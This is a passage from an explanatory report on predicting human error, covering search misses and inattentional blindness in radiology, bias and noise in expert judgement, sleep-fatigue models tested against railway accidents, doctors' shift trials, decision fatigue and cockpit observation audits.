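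The original explanation, that people stop searching too early after a first finding, fits only some of the evidence. In one study, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one, which suggests they had not stopped early. Later experiments found that people who searched for less time after a first finding missed more. *Satisfaction of search*, an August 2026 study using a task that resembled reading medical images, also linked misses to ending the search early.

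There are two main rival explanations for why people miss other targets after finding one. The first finding may make them look for similar things and overlook different ones, or it may take up attention and memory that they need for the rest of the search. One result supports the second explanation: people missed fewer targets when researchers removed the first one from the screen once it had been found. Which explanation is right matters to hospitals because telling radiologists to keep looking will do little if their memory is the problem.

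The effect is hard to measure, as *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* pointed out in 2020. Suppose a radiologist finds a faint fracture in 60 of 100 images when it is the only injury. An obvious fracture is then added to every image, and she still finds the faint one 60 times, in 20 cases before she sees the obvious one. Many researchers would discard those 20 cases because they want to know what happens after she finds the obvious fracture. That leaves 40 successes in 80 images, so her detection rate seems to fall from 60% to 50% even though the obvious fracture had no effect on her.

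Some radiology studies avoided this mistake by including every case, and still found the effect. In at least one other study, the effect became statistically significant only after the researchers left out some cases. The weakness is probably real, but published estimates of its size may be too high.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

People concentrating on one task often fail to notice something unexpected, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

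The gorilla experiment used an image that would never appear in a patient's scan, so it does not measure how often radiologists miss disease. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test, in which 50 radiologists were also searching for lung nodules. The last scan showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes.

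Even this test may overstate the danger. The radiologists were asked to click on nodules, whereas a hospital would expect them to report on the whole scan. Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most did not clearly show that inattentional blindness caused the misses. For example, people who know that something else might appear may divide their attention between two tasks, which is a different problem.

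Expectation clearly affects what experts notice, whatever the mechanism. In another study that Hults and colleagues describe, specialists doing a routine reading of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed the lesions in 21 patients. Colleagues told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. A hospital that knows this can ask a second reader to look for something different.

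Choosing readers for their ability or experience may not reduce how often they miss unexpected objects. A meta-analysis covering 74 groups of people found that standard tests of attention, memory and intelligence did not strongly predict who would notice an unexpected object. In the breast-mass study, years of experience and the number of scans read each week did not predict this either.

### Whether experts can identify a bias in a case

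A researcher who adds a misleading detail to a case knows which bias she is testing, whereas after a real misdiagnosis, someone has to work out from the records what the doctor was thinking.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether experts can identify cognitive biases in how a doctor handled a case. The 37 physicians who took part were all members of a society for improving diagnosis, so they were probably more familiar with these biases than most doctors. Each read eight ambiguous cases describing how a doctor had investigated a patient, and picked out the biases they saw from a list. The outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

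The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They therefore showed hindsight bias themselves while looking for biases in others. Depending on the bias, they were 73% to 125% more likely to report it when the outcome was bad.

Their agreement on whether individual biases were present was also barely better than chance, at 0.000 to 0.044. Military officers using HFACS averaged 0.75 on a similar scale.

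Experiments with planted details have demonstrated several biases, so this result doesn't show that biases are imaginary. The cases were also short and deliberately ambiguous, and 37 people is a small sample. But if specialists who know the whole case and its outcome can't agree on whether a particular bias affected it, they probably can't predict which bias will affect the next case.

The result also casts doubt on any count of biases taken from case reviews. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, a teaching study, 24 residents each presented a case of their own and named the biases in it. All of them named some, with an average of 3.7 per case, but nobody had an independent way to check whether those biases had caused the problem.

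### Bias or missing knowledge

Many medical teachers still believe that doctors misdiagnose mainly because they reason badly. A January 2026 guide, *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, attributes errors largely to biases rather than gaps in knowledge. Support for this view comes mostly from reviews of past cases. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* cites a well-known study of 100 diagnostic errors, in which the reviewers attributed only about 3% to a lack of knowledge.

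Geoffrey Norman, one of Zwaan's co-authors, and several colleagues have argued instead that missing knowledge causes more diagnostic errors than bias does. They note that reviewers who know the outcome can't identify biases reliably, as the test with 37 physicians showed. They also dispute the idea that errors come from thinking too fast, since doctors often reach correct diagnoses more quickly than wrong ones. They add that teaching doctors to recognise biases has done little to reduce errors, while helping them organise their medical knowledge has produced small but consistent gains.

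One of the 100 errors shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. A doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient with a high white blood cell count. The count had been stable for some time, and the patient had a bone marrow disorder that could explain it. The reviewers decided the doctor had overestimated the importance of the count. But a doctor who did not know that the disorder could raise the count would have made the same mistake.

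When researchers look for both bias and flawed understanding, they tend to find both. In *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors*, participants explained their thinking as they answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers found signs of bias in 59% of the items and signs of flawed understanding in 61%, so at least a fifth of the items showed both. One participant chose an antibiotic partly because people had always said to cover for a particular bacterium. The researchers coded this as a bias towards whatever comes easily to mind, but someone who knew when that cover was necessary would not have had to rely on a remembered rule.

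An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a similar degree. That seems fairer than attributing most errors to either one. The case reviews behind the "mostly bias" view have the faults that Zwaan and colleagues exposed, but those faults don't show that gaps in knowledge explain most errors.

The dispute matters for prediction because the two causes differ in how well they help predict errors. A hospital can test a doctor and discover, before any patient arrives, that she doesn't know how to recognise a certain disease, which makes her more likely than usual to make an error on a patient who has it. A general tendency such as anchoring applies to almost every doctor and almost every patient, so it helps the hospital much less in deciding whom to check.

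### Scatter between colleagues and within one person

Even a complete list of biases would leave out errors that have no common direction. Psychologists call unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case "noise". Colleagues can judge the same case differently, and so can one person on different days.

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a disease. At one clinic, every doctor puts the chance at 40%. At another, half of the doctors say 10% and half say 50%. The doctors at the first clinic have a bias of 10 percentage points and no noise. Those at the second have no bias on average, because their errors cancel out, but every one of them is wrong by 20 points. The usual formula for combining the two is:

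average squared error = bias² + noise²

This gives 10² + 0² = 100 for the first clinic and 0² + 20² = 400 for the second. Subtracting ten points from every estimate would eliminate the first clinic's errors, but no single correction would help the second. A study that measured only average bias would miss the second clinic's errors.

An organisation can measure noise by having several people judge the same cases and, if possible, judge some again later. Ulery and colleagues did both with fingerprint examiners. In the first round, 169 examiners each received about 100 pairs of prints, some from the same finger and some from different fingers. For each usable pair, they could declare a match, rule one out or call the evidence inconclusive. Seven months later, 72 of them each judged 25 of their original pairs again without knowing they had seen them before.

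Fingerprint examiners often disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough to support a conclusion. At least 90% of them agreed on this for 73% of the pairs from the same finger, but for only 56% of the pairs from different fingers. When retested, examiners repeated 90.0% of their own decisions on pairs from the same finger and 85.9% on pairs from different fingers. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite conclusion.

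This scatter limits how well anyone could predict an examiner's decisions. Suppose each decision is a choice between two answers, and an examiner who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer 90% of the time. If she is equally consistent on every pair, she must give her usual answer about 95% of the time, because 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.90. Someone who knew her usual answer to every pair would still mispredict about one decision in 20. If she is instead inconsistent only on a few pairs, where she is equally likely to give either answer, that person would mispredict about one decision in ten.

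The inconsistency was concentrated on particular pairs and was more common on those the examiners had rated as difficult. A laboratory could therefore predict fairly well which cases needed a second opinion, but not what that opinion would be.

Serious errors were harder to foresee. The examiners wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the true matches they compared, and they repeated 30% of these errors on the retest. False matches, which could send an innocent person to prison, were much rarer, at about 0.1% of comparisons between different fingers. They were also the hardest to predict from past errors, because no two examiners made a false match on the same pair, and none of the four that the researchers retested happened again.

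### What training achieves

Teaching people about their biases might help them correct those biases, but the evidence is mixed. Ginsburg (2025) says in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a teaching paper for emergency doctors, that studies tend to show some benefit. In one experiment cited in the January 2026 teaching guide, final-year medical students who had learned about biases did significantly better than a comparison group on five cases. But the researchers had built common biases into those cases, and students who have just learned about biases will be looking for them.

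Training seems to work best when it teaches a specific skill. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, published in April 2025, cites experiments in which a short explanation of base-rate neglect helped people avoid it. Some other forms of training improved decisions outside the classroom or still had an effect months later. A doctor who learns to turn percentages into counts can use that method whenever she sees a test result. A general warning about anchoring is less useful because it includes no method, and Zwaan and colleagues' results suggest that she may not recognise the bias when it occurs.

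Explaining a bias to people may not reduce it at all. In 2025, *A new dimension of simplified science communication* tested a four-and-a-half-minute video about the "easiness effect", in which people who have read a simplified account of some science rely too much on their own judgement. The video explained the effect in detail but did not reduce it.

*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (March 2026) tested 416 people in four groups to see whether training would help them predict how well they would do on a task. Training brought their predictions closer to their actual results, but differences between the groups explained only about 6% of the variation in how far off the predictions were. Training did not significantly change whether people tended to be overconfident or underconfident.

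There is even less evidence from the workplace. The November 2026 paper *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* reports that a review of 77 studies of bias in nursing found only five that had tested a remedy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that efforts aimed only at removing bias have had inconsistent benefits in diagnosis.

Failures of perception are just as hard to correct. A 2017 study, *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, found that showing people where they had looked did not make them better at searching. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, notes that most attempts to stop people missing rare targets have had little success.

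Changing what people see has worked better than telling them to be careful. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched a short run of pictures with many targets and learned after each picture whether they were right. They then became more willing to report a target, and remained so when targets became rare again. But it is hard to know how far to push people. In a simulated mammogram task, researchers exaggerated how many cancers people had missed, and those people became too ready to see cancer where there was none.

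## Fatigue, workload and time of day

Radiologists can miss rare cancers even when wide awake, but other errors depend more on the person's state. Employers try to prevent these by limiting hours, scheduling breaks and capping workloads. Analysts who estimate error probabilities treat tiredness and workload as performance shaping factors and choose a multiplier for each. Sleep researchers use mathematical models to forecast, from next month's roster, how alert each worker should be at any minute.

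### Sleep pressure and the daily rhythm

Most of these models descend from the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982 and developed with two colleagues in 1984. It combines a pressure to sleep, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep, with a daily (circadian) rhythm, which makes people sleepier at night however long they have been awake. Skeldon and Dijk write in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (2025) that every current model for managing fatigue risk relies to some extent on these two principles.

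On a scale from 0 to 1, sleep pressure (*H*) follows two equations:

while awake: *H* = 1 − (1 − *H*₀) × e^(−*t*/18.2)

while asleep: *H* = *H*₀ × e^(−*t*/4.2)

Here *t* is the number of hours since the person woke up or fell asleep, and *H*₀ is the pressure at that moment. Pressure rises quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches 1. It falls much faster than it rises, so eight hours of sleep can make up for 16 hours awake.

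Someone who keeps to that pattern wakes with a pressure of about 0.09. After 20 hours awake, the pressure is 1 − 0.91 × e^(−20/18.2), or 0.70. In Skeldon and Dijk's version, the daily rhythm is a wave with a height of 0.12. If alertness is lowest at 4 a.m., the rhythm adds 0.12 to a person's sleepiness then and subtracts 0.12 at 4 p.m. Borbély represented total sleepiness by the gap between the two processes, as *Treatise on an alternative perspective on the two-process model of sleep regulation* explains. This gives the following results for three workers who all slept well before getting up:

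| Worker | Sleep pressure | Daily rhythm | Sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m., awake for 8 hours | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| 4 a.m., awake for 4 hours | 0.27 | +0.12 | 0.39 |
| 4 a.m., awake for 20 hours | 0.70 | +0.12 | 0.82 |

The worker who got up at midnight has less sleep pressure than the worker at 4 p.m., but is sleepier because of the time of day. The worker who has been up for 20 hours is more than twice as sleepy as either. In the model, a person falls asleep when sleep pressure reaches a threshold, which also varies with the time of day. The worker who has been up for 20 hours reached that threshold shortly before midnight and has needed extra effort to stay awake since then.

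The numbers are less certain than they look in the equations. According to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*, the values 18.2 and 4.2 come from a study of eight healthy people. Skeldon and Dijk point out that a related model with a time constant of about 45 hours produces similar sleep patterns, and that longer values may be better for predicting performance. A sleepiness of 0.82 is also not an error rate. Borbély wanted to explain when people sleep, so other researchers had to measure how many more errors people make when they are sleepy.

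### How software scores a roster

One of the best-known programs for this purpose is FAST, also called SAFTE-FAST, which is scheduling software built on the SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness) model. Researchers developed the model for the US Army and Air Force. *The Sleep of Shift Workers in a Remote Mining Operation* explains that it accounts for sleep pressure, the body clock and sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel just after waking.

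*Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules* (Hursh, Raslear and colleagues, 2008) describes how the software estimates when train crews sleep, since railways rarely know. A planner enters the start and end times of each shift. The software assumes that people go to bed at 10 p.m. if they can, sleep for at most eight hours a day and do not sleep between noon and 8 p.m. It also rules out sleep while they are working, commuting or getting ready after a call to duty.

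The software then calculates an "effectiveness" score for every waking minute. The score goes up to 100 and tracks how fast people respond on a simple reaction-time test. Someone who sleeps for eight hours and gets up at 7 a.m. scores 97 at 4 p.m. and 70 at 4 a.m. the next morning, if still awake. After a week of sleeping four hours a night, the same person would score 72 and 48 at those times. Hursh and colleagues equate a score of 70 with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the drink-driving limit in most American states.

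The model sets no minimum safe score, and *Forecasting crew fatigue risk on international flights under different policies in China* recommends comparing scores with each other rather than with a threshold. A planner can therefore use the software to choose the better of two rosters, but needs accident records to know how dangerous a score of 70 is.

### The test against railway accidents

Hursh and colleagues looked for this link in the records of five American freight railways. They obtained the work histories of crews for the 30 days before about 400 accidents with human causes and 1,000 accidents caused by faults in track or equipment. From these, they calculated each crew member's score at the time of the accident, and how much of the preceding month's work everyone had done at each score. They then compared the two:

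risk ratio = share of accidents at a given score ÷ share of working time at that score

Crews spent 2.7% of their working time at scores of 50 or below, but 4.5% of the crew members in human-caused accidents had scores that low. The ratio of these two percentages is about 1.65, which means a 65% increase in risk. A ratio of 1 would mean that the score makes no difference. This ratio can't be calculated from counts of tired drivers in crash records, because those records don't include the share of working time that drivers spend tired.

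| Effectiveness score | Share of working time | Share of crew members in human-caused accidents | Difference from average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 42% | 35% | −16% |
| 90 or below | 58% | 65% | +11% |
| 80 or below | 35% | 40% | +14% |
| 70 or below | 19% | 23% | +21% |
| 60 or below | 7% | 10% | +39% |
| 50 or below | 2.7% | 4.5% | +65% |

The accidents caused by track and equipment served as a comparison group, and their risk did not consistently rise as scores fell. This comparison is the best part of the design because equipment failures should also have become more common if low scores had only marked dangerous routes or bad weather. It doesn't rule out every other explanation, since darkness could make a wrongly set switch harder to notice without causing more track or equipment failures. Hursh and colleagues accept that something else connected with work schedules could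 have caused the extra accidents.

The reported correlation of −0.93 between effectiveness and the risk of human-caused accidents comes from only six points, one for each band of scores, and each point averages a large amount of working time. Grouping data this way hides most of the variation. If you sorted a town's adults into six bands by height, average weight would probably rise almost in a straight line from band to band, even though many short people weigh more than many tall ones. The correlation shows that average risk rises steadily as scores fall, but not how well the score separates crews who will have an accident from those who won't.

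Accident risk also rises much less than alertness falls. According to the model, a person with a score of 70 has five times as many lapses of attention as someone well rested, and a person with a score of 50 has 12 times as many. Yet accident risk was only 21% higher at scores of 70 or below and 65% higher at 50 or below. Most lapses on a train probably happen when the driver doesn't need to do anything, and many human-caused accidents have nothing to do with tiredness. The software's estimates of sleep must also be wrong for many people, which would make the effect of tiredness look smaller than it is.

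Hursh and colleagues analysed 161 regular night workers separately. Human causes accounted for 36% of the accidents involving these workers, compared with 27% for everyone else. Within this group, though, the link between the software's score and accident risk was not statistically significant. That could be due to chance, given the small sample, but there is still little evidence that the software can identify the worst hours for the workers most likely to be tired.

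Tests of other models have been less encouraging. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models* applied a similar method to a rival program, FAID, using 732 human-caused accidents. FAID's scores were related to accidents, but researchers could tell how much risk each score represented only by comparing FAID with a model that had already passed the test. Sherry and Philbrick (2017), in *Modelling the effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures in rail operations*, report that comparisons of several models found little difference between them. None predicted the effects of several nights of short sleep in a row very well, and this is the kind of sleep loss railway workers usually have.

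*Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*, a study of Brazilian aircrew, used software that scores crew effectiveness. The average score fell only from about 98 to 94 as crew members' ratings of their own tiredness went from lowest to highest. The paper warns that the software may often miss fatigue. But these ratings are an imperfect standard too, because some people who feel sleepy still perform well.

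### Who copes with lost sleep

SAFTE-FAST gives the same score to everyone with the same schedule, although sleep loss affects some people much more than others. According to *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, about a third of healthy adults perform much worse after even moderate sleep loss. Another third perform moderately worse, and the rest show little or no decline even after severe loss. Depending on the measure, stable differences between people explain 50–95% of the variation in how much performance falls.

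Laboratories usually measure fatigue with a vigilance test, in which people respond as fast as they can each time a signal appears and researchers count the lapses. Suppose three drivers take the test after a night without sleep and have 2, 10 and 30 lapses. A model based on the average would predict 14 lapses for each driver, which gives the correct total of 42 but is wrong for all three.

These differences seem to be lasting traits. People who do badly on the vigilance test after one night without sleep tend to do badly again weeks later, and *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* found similar stability in heart rate and how often people's eyes closed. Genes appear to matter too. In a twin study described in *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults*, identical twins were much more alike than fraternal twins in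 how they reacted to a lost night. Differences between pairs accounted for 56.2% of the variation among identical twins, but only 14.5% among fraternal twins.

*Inter-Individual Differences in Neurobehavioural Impairment following Sleep Restriction* notes that differences in impairment between people also grow as sleep pressure increases. A model of the average person is therefore least accurate about individuals when they are most tired, which is when an employer most needs to know how each will perform.

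Researchers cannot yet reliably predict who is vulnerable to sleep loss. *Genetic Markers* reports no definitive predictor. *Using a Single Daytime Performance Test to Identify Most Individuals at High-Risk* calls earlier attempts only moderately successful and proposes a short test taken while rested. Because the trait is stable, an employer could instead keep each worker awake for a night and record the results, but few workers would welcome this. The results would show who reacts slowly when tired, but not which diagnosis or signal that person would get wrong.

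### Two trials of doctors' shifts

Trainee doctors have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more, which has let hospitals run experiments on fatigue during real work. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* analysed 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 first-year trainees in the United States. Compared with months without long shifts, the odds that a trainee reported a serious error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four long shifts and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. But the trainees themselves judged whether fatigue had caused an error, and someone who has just worked through the night is more likely to blame fatigue.

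Two randomised trials, which gave opposite results, avoided this problem by having physicians follow the trainees around the hospital. Other physicians, who did not know each trainee's schedule, then judged which incidents were serious errors.

| | Boston trial (2004) | ROSTERS trial (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Two adult intensive care units at one hospital | Six children's intensive care units |
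| Trainees | First year | Second year or above |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, long shifts | 136.0 | 79.0 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, shorter shifts | 100.1 | 97.1 |
| Staffing on shorter shifts | Four trainees instead of three | 8.8 patients per trainee instead of 6.7 |

The first trial, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004), split each overnight shift between two people so that nobody worked more than about 16 hours at a time. Trainees slept nearly an hour more each day. On the old schedule, they made 36% more serious errors overall and 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors than on the new one. The trial did not show that fewer patients were harmed, but it was far too small to detect such a difference.

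Sixteen years later, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues expected to confirm this result in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020). Trainees again slept more on the shorter shifts. The share of days on which they slept for less than four hours fell from 25% to 9%, and they did better on tests of alertness. But they made serious errors at 1.53 times the rate on the long-shift schedule, after adjusting for differences between hospitals and periods.

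The most likely explanation is workload. In Boston, four trainees scheduled for 60 to 63 hours a week replaced three scheduled for 77 to 81, so total hours hardly changed. The ROSTERS hospitals chose how to staff the new schedule themselves, and each trainee ended up with about 30% more patients. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* describes fatigue as depending on the intensity of work as well as its length and timing, and a shorter shift with more patients reduces the length but increases the intensity.

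Results from the individual hospitals fit this explanation. Errors rose at the three that had the most patients per trainee before the trial, fell at the one that had the fewest, and hardly changed at the other two. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports that one unit had four or five patients per trainee at the start and another already had ten.

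But the trial did not assign workloads at random, and six hospitals are too few to separate the effect of workload from other differences between them. When the researchers adjusted for the exact number of patients per trainee, the shorter shifts seemed to reduce errors by 46%. When they sorted workloads into four groups instead, the reduction was 26%, and with three groups the shorter shifts seemed to increase errors by 32%. The result changes direction with the number of groups, so it can't settle the question, and the researchers call their workload findings exploratory.

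Shorter shifts also mean that doctors hand over patients more often, and information can get lost each time. Handovers are a weaker explanation for the rise in errors, because they increased at all six ROSTERS hospitals but errors rose at only three. They also increased in Boston, where errors fell. Two larger trials, FIRST in surgery and iCOMPARE in internal medicine, found that limits on shift length made no difference to deaths, but neither specified how hospitals should reorganise the work.

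The two-process model, applied to the ROSTERS schedules, would have correctly predicted that the trainees would be more alert. The researchers predicted that the trainees would also make fewer errors, but this was wrong. Knowing that a condition raises the risk of error is not enough to predict what happens when a hospital changes it, because other conditions may change at the same time.

### Interruptions on drug rounds

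Interruptions are one way a heavy workload might cause errors. Westbrook and colleagues linked each interruption of nurses in Sydney to 12.7% more clinical errors. If that increase compounds with each interruption, four interruptions would raise the number of errors by about 61% (1.127⁴ ≈ 1.61). Even then, more than 95% of drug administrations would be free of major errors.

The Sydney study could not show that interruptions caused the errors, because nurses may be interrupted more often when the ward is busy or the patients are very ill. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* gives better evidence of cause because it used a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where the researchers controlled when nurses were interrupted. Some tasks also seemed especially vulnerable. Of 18 interrupted nurses, 16 made errors when checking the volume of drug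 in a syringe and 17 when programming a pump. After the researchers introduced measures to protect these tasks, the share of interrupted nurses who made errors fell to 11 of 19 on each, which is still more than half.

Real wards have proved harder to change. In the French trial of "do not interrupt" vests, Berdot and colleagues recorded a slight rise in interruptions on the wards that received the vests, from 13.4% of administrations before the trial to 15.0% once nurses wore them. Nurses without vests were interrupted more often, in 20.8% of administrations, but their rate had also been higher before the trial, at 23.8%.

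*Working in a minefield*, a study based on interviews with nurses, says that reviews have found little or no evidence that efforts to reduce interruptions prevent drug errors or harm to patients. One reason may be that many interruptions are part of the job. A nurse wearing a "do not interrupt" vest still has to stop when another patient needs help or a medicine is missing from the trolley.

### Decision fatigue

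Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people out, so that they increasingly choose whatever is easiest or safest. It is meant to arise from a few hours' work rather than a lost night's sleep. If the effect were strong, an organisation could predict both when people's judgement would get worse and which choices they would favour.

The most famous evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and two colleagues. The share of prisoners who received a favourable ruling fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to its original level after a food break. The researchers concluded that tired judges default to refusing parole, which keeps things as they are.

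This conclusion depends on the order of cases being effectively random, and critics argued that it was not. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Suppose a judge approves 60% of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 20% of the others. If the first seven prisoners of the morning have lawyers and the last three don't, the approval rate will fall from 60% to 20% even if the judge never gets tired.

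Another objection is that favourable rulings tend to take longer than refusals. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore hear mostly short ones at the end of the session, and these are more often refusals. Both explanations could be partly right and fatigue could still have some effect. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) report in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that the critics mostly argued that the effect was smaller than it seemed, and that later studies of judges have had mixed results.

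The idea has spread to other professions. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them on healthcare. One of the others analysed 605,835 forecasts of company earnings and found that analysts were less accurate when they issued many on the same day. But analysts may issue most of their forecasts on days when many companies publish results, when they also have less time for each one. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* still cites the parole study as a demonstration of the effect, along with findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day.

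Andersson and colleagues tested the idea on a Swedish telephone service whose nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, on a five-point scale. Before seeing the data, they published their predictions and exactly how they would test them. They expected tired nurses to give higher ratings, which is the safe choice, and to rely more on the rating they usually gave for the caller's type of problem.

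The service suited this test because calls go to nurses in an essentially random order. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift work alongside others who have just arrived. Those finishing their shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the new arrivals had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Any difference between their ratings was therefore unlikely to come from the patients. The researchers also compared calls just before a break with calls just after it. The full records covered 231,076 calls, but these strict comparisons used between 2,779 and 9,648.

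Neither prediction held to any useful extent. Nurses near the end of their shift rated calls as more urgent by only about 0.07 of a point, and they were about as likely as the others to give their usual rating. Just before a break, the differences were small and opposite to the predictions.

The researchers calculated that the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This overstates the evidence for no effect, because their calculation treated a shift of ten points on a five-point scale as quite plausible, which made a small effect look like none. The estimated difference of 0.07 is a better guide. The true difference could be about twice that without contradicting the data, but it would still be small.

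In the same study, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. The rise is more likely due to a change in the calls than to decision fatigue, since people with minor problems can, for example, ring their local clinic during the day. But a researcher could easily mistake it for fatigue, which would produce the same pattern.

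The researchers measured whether nurses' ratings shifted, not whether they were accurate. A tired nurse could make more errors without changing the average by rating some calls too high and others too low. The result is evidence against a strong tendency towards safe or habitual choices, but it doesn't show that nurses judge as accurately in their seventh hour as in their first.

### Average risk and the single shift

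In the railway data, average risk is a poor guide to what will happen on one shift. A manager who treated any score of 70 or below as a warning would flag 19% of all working time, but only 23% of the crew members who have human-caused accidents. Calculated across all the bands that Hursh and colleagues published, the score's AUROC, which measures how well it picks out the people who will have accidents, is about 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. The same score had a correlation of −0.93 with average risk, because correlation measures how steadily the average changes with the score.

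Hursh and colleagues do not claim to predict individual accidents, and they say that schedule data alone can't determine how tired a particular person is. Records of actual sleep, health and past performance would improve the forecast, but they still wouldn't show which signal a tired driver will miss or whether the track will be empty when it happens.

Averages are more useful for planning. If every working hour were as safe as those scoring above 90, the railways would have about 16% fewer human-caused accidents, assuming tiredness explains the difference. That would mean giving up most night work. Replacing only the hours scoring 70 or below with average hours from the rest of the schedule would prevent about 5% of human-caused accidents. The real benefit could be greater, since the software only estimates when people sleep. Planners would also have to make sure the safer roster did not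 give each person more work, as the new schedule did in the ROSTERS hospitals.

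## What observation and incident records capture and miss

The railway study could link tired crews to accidents because railways keep records of accidents. Most errors never lead to an accident, so researchers need another way to count how often professionals make them in ordinary work.

Suppose a first officer sets the autopilot to level off at 6,000 feet instead of 9,000, and the captain notices and corrects it five seconds later. No accident investigator will hear about it. The flight recorder may have captured the wrong setting, but *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) points out that such data show what happened and not why. The pilots could report the slip if they thought it worth the trouble, but a trained observer sitting behind them would write it down.

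Each of the main ways of counting errors has its own blind spot:

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Events that somebody noticed and chose to describe | Errors that nobody noticed or that staff consider normal; the number of chances to err |
| Accident files | The chain of events behind a serious failure | Errors that did no harm |
| Review of patient charts | Harm that shows in the notes | Harmless errors, and anything staff did not write down |
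| Trained observers | Everyday errors, including harmless ones | What people were thinking, very rare errors, and how people work when nobody is watching |

### Observers in the cockpit

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots were using what they had learned in a new teamwork course. Its existing checks could not show this, because they measured how well pilots could fly more than how crews normally worked together. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes how the airline and a University of Texas research group put observers on more than 450 scheduled flights. Two years later, Continental Airlines ran the first LOSA that also recorded errors and what crews did about them.

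The rules of a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) are meant to keep pilots from acting differently because they are being watched. Observers use the spare cockpit seat on regular flights, never on training or test flights. If a crew refuses, the observer takes another flight. Observers don't record names, dates or flight numbers, and the airline and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the results for discipline. Most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline. They train for five days and usually watch no more than 15 flights each, because writing up one flight can take three or four hours. A panel then reviews the logged errors and corrects doubtful ones, such as a "missed" callout that no written procedure requires.

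*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises observations from more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines. Observers saw at least one error on about 80% of flights, and about three per flight on average. These figures include deliberate shortcuts, which safety specialists normally call violations. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. If crews still made three errors per flight, there would be more than two million errors for every accident.

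About 75% of the errors had no further effect, 6% led to a second error, and 19% put the aircraft in an "undesired state" (LOSA's term), such as the wrong altitude. Good crew work does not explain all the harmless cases. Crews failed to notice or did not respond to about 45% of errors. Since only 25% of errors led to anything worse, at least 20% were harmless even though nobody acted on them.

Whether an error had further effects depended heavily on its type. Procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist item, made up half of all errors but slightly less than a quarter of those with further effects. Errors in handling the aircraft made up a third of the total but three-quarters of those with further effects. That works out to more than half of handling errors leading to something worse, against about one in eight procedural errors. The difference is partly due to how the categories are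 defined, because flying too fast on an approach counts as a handling error and is already very nearly an undesired state. Descent, approach and landing accounted for about 40% of errors and 55% of those with further effects.

Errors also clustered on some flights. If errors fell at random, averaging three per flight, only about 5% of flights would have none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), but observers found none on 20%. This fits Schneier and Sanders's claim that human mistakes cluster, although some of the clustering may come from differences between airlines or observers. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that one airline's first audit found errors on 94% of flights, and as many as 20 on a single flight.

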